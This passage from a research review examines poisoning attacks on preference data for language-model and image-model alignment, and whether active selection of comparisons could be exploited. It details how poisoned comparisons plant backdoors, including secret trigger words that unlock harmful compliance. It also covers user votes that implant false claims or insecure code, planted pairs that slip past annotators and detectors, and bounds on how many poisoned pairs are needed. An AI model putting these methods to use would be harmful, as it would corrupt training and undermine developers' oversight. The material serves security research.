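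This system labels exactly one pair for every prompt, so the attacker's share of the labels equals their share of the prompts, as it would without active learning. Melikidze and colleagues leave the active selection of prompts to future work.

The selection rule chooses which responses to compare. If it chose at random, a response from any one of the 30 models would appear in one pair out of 15. A rule could in principle pick the same model every time, so someone who supplied one model could get its responses into up to 15 times as many comparisons as under random selection. Some models probably get part of this advantage without any attack, because a rule that favors large gaps in quality tends to select consistently bad answers. The supplier still can't decide which response wins, and the model being trained learns to avoid whatever a losing response contains.

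Other systems do make prompts compete. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested a rule that first ranks prompts by entropy. The model in training writes several responses to each prompt, and the entropy is roughly

H = −(1/M) Σ log π(response),

where M is the number of responses. Prompts score highly when the model has no particular answer it is likely to give. From the highest-ranked prompts, the rule then takes the pairs with the largest gap in implied reward, which are the pairs the model is *most* sure about. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that the standard criteria from experimental design suit preference data badly, and propose two more algorithms.

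An attacker can't assume that a preference learner will select "uncertain" items. A pair of responses with nearly equal scores would rank high under a margin rule but low under DeltaUCB, unless the reward model's uncertainty about the two scores was also high.

### Who can add prompts, responses and labels

An image that someone plants in a pool is a complete item. A comparison has three parts, and they often come from different people:

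| Contributor | Prompt | Responses | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| User whose conversations the operator logs | Yes | Only through the prompt | Only if the operator trains on users' votes |
| Contributor to a public prompt collection | Yes | Only through the prompt | No |
| Supplier of a model that writes responses | No | Yes, for that model | No |
| Annotator who also writes prompts | Yes | Only through the prompt | Yes |
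| Contributor of complete pairs | Yes | Yes | Depends on who labels them |

Users are the least privileged group, but they may have two of the three parts. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) note in *LLM Hypnosis* that companies often collect feedback from ordinary users as well as paid annotators, and periodically update their models with it. A user who writes a prompt and votes on the reply supplies both an item and its label. In the image attacks, only someone who had corrupted an annotator could do that.

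Annotators can also both write a prompt and rank the two responses to it, as they did in the Anthropic data set that many studies use. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, suggest giving the two jobs to different people, which would leave a dishonest prompt writer dependent on an honest ranker. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) notes that developers often gather fine-tuning data from outside contractors, and that attackers could infiltrate the contractors' staff.

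Contributors to public prompt collections and suppliers of open models are closer to the outsider in the earlier sections, who adds material and leaves the labelling to others. But neither has as much control as someone who uploads a photograph, because the prompt writer doesn't write the responses and the model supplier doesn't choose the prompts.

Mistakes in public preference data can also last a long time. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) notes that a scoring bug in UltraFeedback went unnoticed for months until someone inspected the data by hand. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples. The bug was accidental, and an attacker would need only a much smaller error.

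### Annotators with a secret word

Rando and Tramèr studied an attacker who is an annotator and writes prompts. The attacker wants a language model to obey harmful requests that contain a secret word, so they write harmful prompts that include the word and mark the more harmful response as the better one. Other annotators label honestly, so the model should learn to refuse harmful requests unless they contain the word.

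The researchers simulated this by adding the trigger word to some of the conversations in Anthropic's data and swapping the preferred and rejected responses. Without poisoning, a reward model preferred the safer response in about 73% of test conversations, with or without the trigger. Poisoning 0.5% of the data (212 comparisons) lowered that figure to 42.5% for conversations with the trigger, and poisoning 5% lowered it to 28.2%. The poisoned models were as accurate as before on ordinary conversations.

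Corrupting the language model took far more poisoned data. The backdoor survived both stages of training only when about 5% of the comparisons, or more than 2,000, were poisoned. With 3% poisoned, the attack still worked if the developer trained for twice as long or the attacker limited the backdoor to a single topic. In the second stage, the language model writes its own responses and the reward model scores them, so the attacker no longer labels anything, but the attacker's prompts still matter because the developer reuses them. Rando and Tramèr think that RLHF may resist poisoning partly because it already has to work despite disagreement among annotators.

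The study had no active selection rule, and the developer trained on every comparison. It did test whether some comparisons make better poison than others, using an attacker that poisoned only the conversations with the largest gap between the harmless and harmful responses, as judged by a clean reward model. This attacker did worse than random choice when poisoning 0.5% of the data, better at 3%, and about the same at 5% or more. A selection rule that favours large gaps would therefore not clearly make this kind of poison more effective, apart from letting more of it in.

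Other attackers have added comparisons they wrote in full. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) describes planted pairs that promote or disparage a chosen entity, such as a company. Again, the poisoned reward models did about as well on clean data as unpoisoned ones.

### Users who vote for the answer they wanted

Hillel and colleagues asked how much an ordinary user could do with only a prompt box and a voting button. Their attacker can't write the response, but can write a prompt that sometimes leads the model to produce a false statement, and vote for that statement when it appears. After the developer trains on these votes, the model may repeat the statement to people who ask an ordinary question.

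The attack needs a prompt that makes the model produce the false statement some of the time. If the model never produced it, the user would have nothing to vote for, and if it always did, a vote would teach it little. The study's two small models, with about 7 billion parameters each, produced the content the user wanted 47% and 68% of the time. GPT-5, a much stronger model, did so 43% of the time.

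In the main experiment, the attacker cast 10% of the 2,000 votes in the training data. The false claims were about an invented animal. The model picked the false claim in 5% of two-option questions before training and 51% afterwards, or 65% if the attacker's prompts had also contained the question that other users would ask. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

Multiple-choice questions make the attack look stronger than it would be in normal use. When the researchers asked open questions about the invented animal or about false financial news, models trained on up to 5,000 votes went back to their original answers, even when 40% of the votes were poisoned. With 10,000 votes, half of them the attacker's, the model gave the false answer 16% of the time, but an outsider is unlikely to supply half of a company's feedback.

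The attack was more effective at changing a tendency than at adding a fact. Hillel and colleagues also voted for code that skipped a standard security check. With the usual 200 poisoned votes, the model left out the check in 60% of its answers to open programming tasks. The model could already write code with or without the check, so the votes only had to make leaving it out more likely.

These results come from a training method that uses single up or down votes. With DPO, the invented claim appeared in 11% of the multiple-choice tests and 5% of the open ones. The researchers call the two methods comparable, but 11% is far below 65%.

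The study had no active selection rule either, and such a rule might not select its prompts. A model that is equally likely to give either of two fixed replies has an entropy of log 2, or 0.69, by the formula that Oh and colleagues used. An ordinary question with a long answer should score far higher, because the model has some freedom at almost every word. The prompts that made this attack work would then rank near the bottom.

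### How many planted comparisons are enough

*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) studies the question mathematically. The attacker starts with a target policy, which specifies how likely the model should be to give each response to each prompt. The attacker then adds comparisons it has already labeled to the training data, until the trained model comes within a set distance of that target.

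The theory assumes a very powerful attacker who knows the learner, its starting point and the existing data, and who can find a pair of responses whose features differ in any way they need. It also assumes simple models, in which either the reward is a weighted sum of features or the logarithm of a response's probability is such a sum plus a constant.

The cleanest result concerns DPO when the attacker writes the entire data set. An attack then exists that uses at most

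n = 2 ⌈ (λ / 2ξ) (‖θ* − θ₀‖ − √ε)² ⌉

comparisons. Here θ₀ holds the parameters of the original model and θ* those of the target, ε sets how close the attacker must get, and λ measures how strongly training holds the model near its starting point. The constant ξ is about 0.278, and the half-brackets mean rounding up. With λ = 1 and √ε = 0.1, a target at a distance of 10 takes at most 352 comparisons, and one at a distance of 20 takes at most 1,424. Doubling the distance roughly quadruples the number. The paper also proves a lower bound of the same form, with a looser value of ε, so an attacker can't do much better.

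For RLHF without a penalty for drifting, the corresponding upper bound is

n = ⌈ ε² λ S A / (ξ σ²) ⌉,

where S is the number of possible prompts, A is the number of possible responses, and ε is now the margin by which the target must beat every alternative. The quantity σ is small when the target is hard to tell apart from similar policies by its features, and a small σ raises the bound.

The theory is less definite when genuine comparisons outnumber planted ones, as they normally do. With n₀ genuine comparisons already in the data, the upper bounds for both methods contain a term that grows in proportion to n₀. These bounds give a number of planted pairs that is enough, and fewer might also work, although Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, summarise the result as showing that an attacker needs a number that grows linearly with the original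 data. The lower bound for DPO in this setting is the earlier one minus n₀, so for a large data set it falls below zero and doesn't exclude an attack of any size, as Nika and colleagues themselves point out.

Studies have reached different conclusions about whether the number or the share of planted items matters more. Hillel and colleagues found that the number mattered most. With 100 poisoned votes among 10,000 genuine ones, their model chose false financial news in 73% of multiple-choice questions, up from 34% without poisoning. Rando and Tramèr concluded that the share was more important than the number of times the model saw a poisoned prompt. The two groups used different training methods and had different goals, so both could be right.

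An active learner that favoured planted comparisons would raise both the number and the share.

The choice of planted items may matter as much as their number. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in a language model's fine-tuning data. They kept the number of poisoned examples fixed and varied only which ones they used, and the attack's success rate ranged from 3% to 80%. To find effective sets, they trained and tested the model a few hundred times, then used the results to rank millions of other sets. They assumed an attacker who knows that the developer will train on the whole set. If an active learner selected only part of it, the attacker would no longer control which poisoned examples were used together.

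Neither *Policy Teaching* nor *Pick Your Poison* includes an active selection rule on the developer's side.

### Planted pairs with honest labels

The preference attack most like the earlier image attacks targets models that generate pictures from text. Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) call it BadReward in *The Alignment Illusion*. The attacker submits prompts, each with two pictures, and honest annotators choose the better one. The attacker wants the finished model to add something to its pictures whenever a prompt contains a certain ordinary word, such as strawberries when the prompt asks for fruit.

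Each planted pair contains a good picture of a fruit other than strawberries and a visibly worse picture. The attacker slightly alters the good one so that a widely used image network gives it nearly the same features as a picture containing strawberries. Like the feature collisions of Müller and Böttinger, this one depends on a shared pretrained model that the attacker can download. People prefer the good picture, so the reward model, which is built on the frozen network, learns to prefer strawberries.

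Duan and colleagues poisoned 2% of the comparisons and tried six combinations of word and addition on two picture models, using two training methods for each. In 21 of the 24 cases, the addition appeared in more than half of the relevant pictures, and the highest rate was 96.9%. The clearest failure was an attempt to turn cats into cartoons. One of the models almost never drew cartoon cats to begin with, so training had little to reinforce.

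To check the labels, the researchers also had three annotators judge each of 120 planted pairs. Together, the annotators chose the intended picture in 91.7% of the pairs. They flagged fewer than 1% of the altered pictures as strange. Six statistical detectors, set to reject 1% of genuine pairs, each caught fewer than 7% of the planted ones.

The attacker in BadReward controls no labels, so the planted pairs meet one of the two requirements for a planted item, which is that it does harm when labelled honestly. They didn't have to meet the other, which is that the learner selects the item, because the study had no active selection rule and used every planted pair in training.

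One of the detector tests suggests how selection rules might treat the planted pairs. A reward model trained on clean data tended to give a planted pair a smaller gap than a genuine one. In a random draw of one of each, the planted pair would have the smaller gap about two thirds of the time. People saw a clear winner, but the altered features lowered the reward model's score for it. A rule that selects large gaps might therefore pass over some of these pairs, and one that selects near-ties might favour them. The evidence is thin, since DeltaUCB also rewards uncertainty and compares responses only within a prompt.

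### What would have to carry over to text

Searches of research preprints on December 6, 2026 found no attack on preference data that used items designed for an active learner to select. The searches did not cover the rest of the web, so an unpublished or obscure example could exist. The closest match was ALA, Zhi and colleagues' attack on image classifiers. An attacker might be able to design comparisons that get selected in the same way, but this is so far an inference from images, and several differences between the two settings make it uncertain.

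An attacker would need to know something about the scores. DeltaUCB depends on a reward model that the operator retrains after every batch and has no reason to share. Guessing the scores with a similar model may not work, since ALA's images lost their advantage when Zhi and colleagues made them using a substitute model. But the reward model in *ActiveUltraFeedback* is built on a frozen language model, and feature collisions exploit that kind of design. Nobody appears to have tried such a collision against it.

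In the image attacks, the model that chose an item was also the model that the item was meant to harm. In preference collection, these can be different models. *ActiveUltraFeedback* uses one reward model to choose comparisons, and the developer trains another model on the resulting data. A planted response would have to be chosen by the reward model and also harm the model trained on it.

Text is also harder to adjust than images. An attacker can change every pixel of a photograph by an amount too small to see, but can't change words that subtly. Replacing a word may alter the meaning or make the sentence odd, and an annotator will read the result. Nika and colleagues assume that the attacker can find a response with the required features, which is reasonable in a proof but leaves out the hardest part of the attack.

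The timing also differs, because the operator often generates the responses after the prompt has entered the pool. Someone who plants a prompt therefore can't compute how the resulting pair will score. The responses may come from 30 different models, or from a model that changes with each round of training. Hillel and colleagues show that this is only a partial barrier, because a prompt can largely determine a model's reply.

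Honest annotators' labels are much less predictable for comparisons of model responses than for images. In the Double Cross test on Amazon's labelling service, nearly every triggered photograph got the label the attacker wanted. Wu had 50 people compare responses from Anthropic's data set, and they agreed with the existing labels only 56.1% of the time. The data set's creators had reported 63% agreement between researchers and annotators. If a planted comparison gets the intended label 63% of the time and the other labels push the model the opposite way, 100 comparisons have about the same effect as 26 that always get the intended label. At the 91.7% that Duan and colleagues measured, they have about the same effect as 83.

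An attacker who depends on honest annotators therefore wants pairs with an obvious winner. A near-tie rule tends to exclude these pairs, while DeltaUCB prioritizes them, at least when the reward model gives the higher score to the response people prefer. In that respect, the newer rules may suit a clean-label attacker better than uncertainty sampling.

Attackers who only want to cause damage have the opposite interest. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of training pairs with the smallest gaps, the reward models lost almost all of their ability to separate good responses from bad. They kept most of that ability when Wu instead reversed the 30% with the largest gaps. A rule that collected near-ties would gather the comparisons on which annotators make the most mistakes and mistakes do the most damage. The operator might not notice, because the reward model's accuracy fell by less than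 one percentage point when Wu reversed 10% of the labels at random.

Asking annotators to explain their choices might not expose altered labels either. In another of Wu's experiments, people chose a response and then had to justify it, but on some trials the page showed them the response they had rejected. They failed to notice in 91% of the 200 trials, and many gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

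AI judges would remove some of the unpredictability, which could help an attacker as easily as an operator. If the judge is a public model, an outsider can find out in advance how it is likely to label a pair. Duan and colleagues did not test whether an AI judge would prefer their altered pictures. Wu found that judges can be easy to sway. When an experimenter calmly told 15 language models that they had chosen the other response, nine of them almost always objected. But when the experimenter pressed them to change a choice, the typical model gave way more than 90% of the time. An outsider who plants text can't have that conversation with the judge, so the result doesn't show that a planted response could exploit this weakness.

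Cheap AI labels also weaken the case for choosing comparisons carefully. An operator who can afford to label the whole pool needs no selection rule, so there is none to attack. Oh and colleagues found that even when the labeling budget is limited, their entropy-based rule did not reliably beat random selection with any of the judges they tried, and each round took about 20 times as long. Its one clear advantage was with a small model, Gemma-2B, which sometimes lost much of its general ability when trained on random pairs but kept it when trained on selected ones. However, they tested only one rule, on models of up to 7 billion parameters, and Melikidze and colleagues got large savings from different rules on a model of about the same size. It is still unclear whether developers of the largest models will find active selection worth using, and an attacker can exploit it only where they do.
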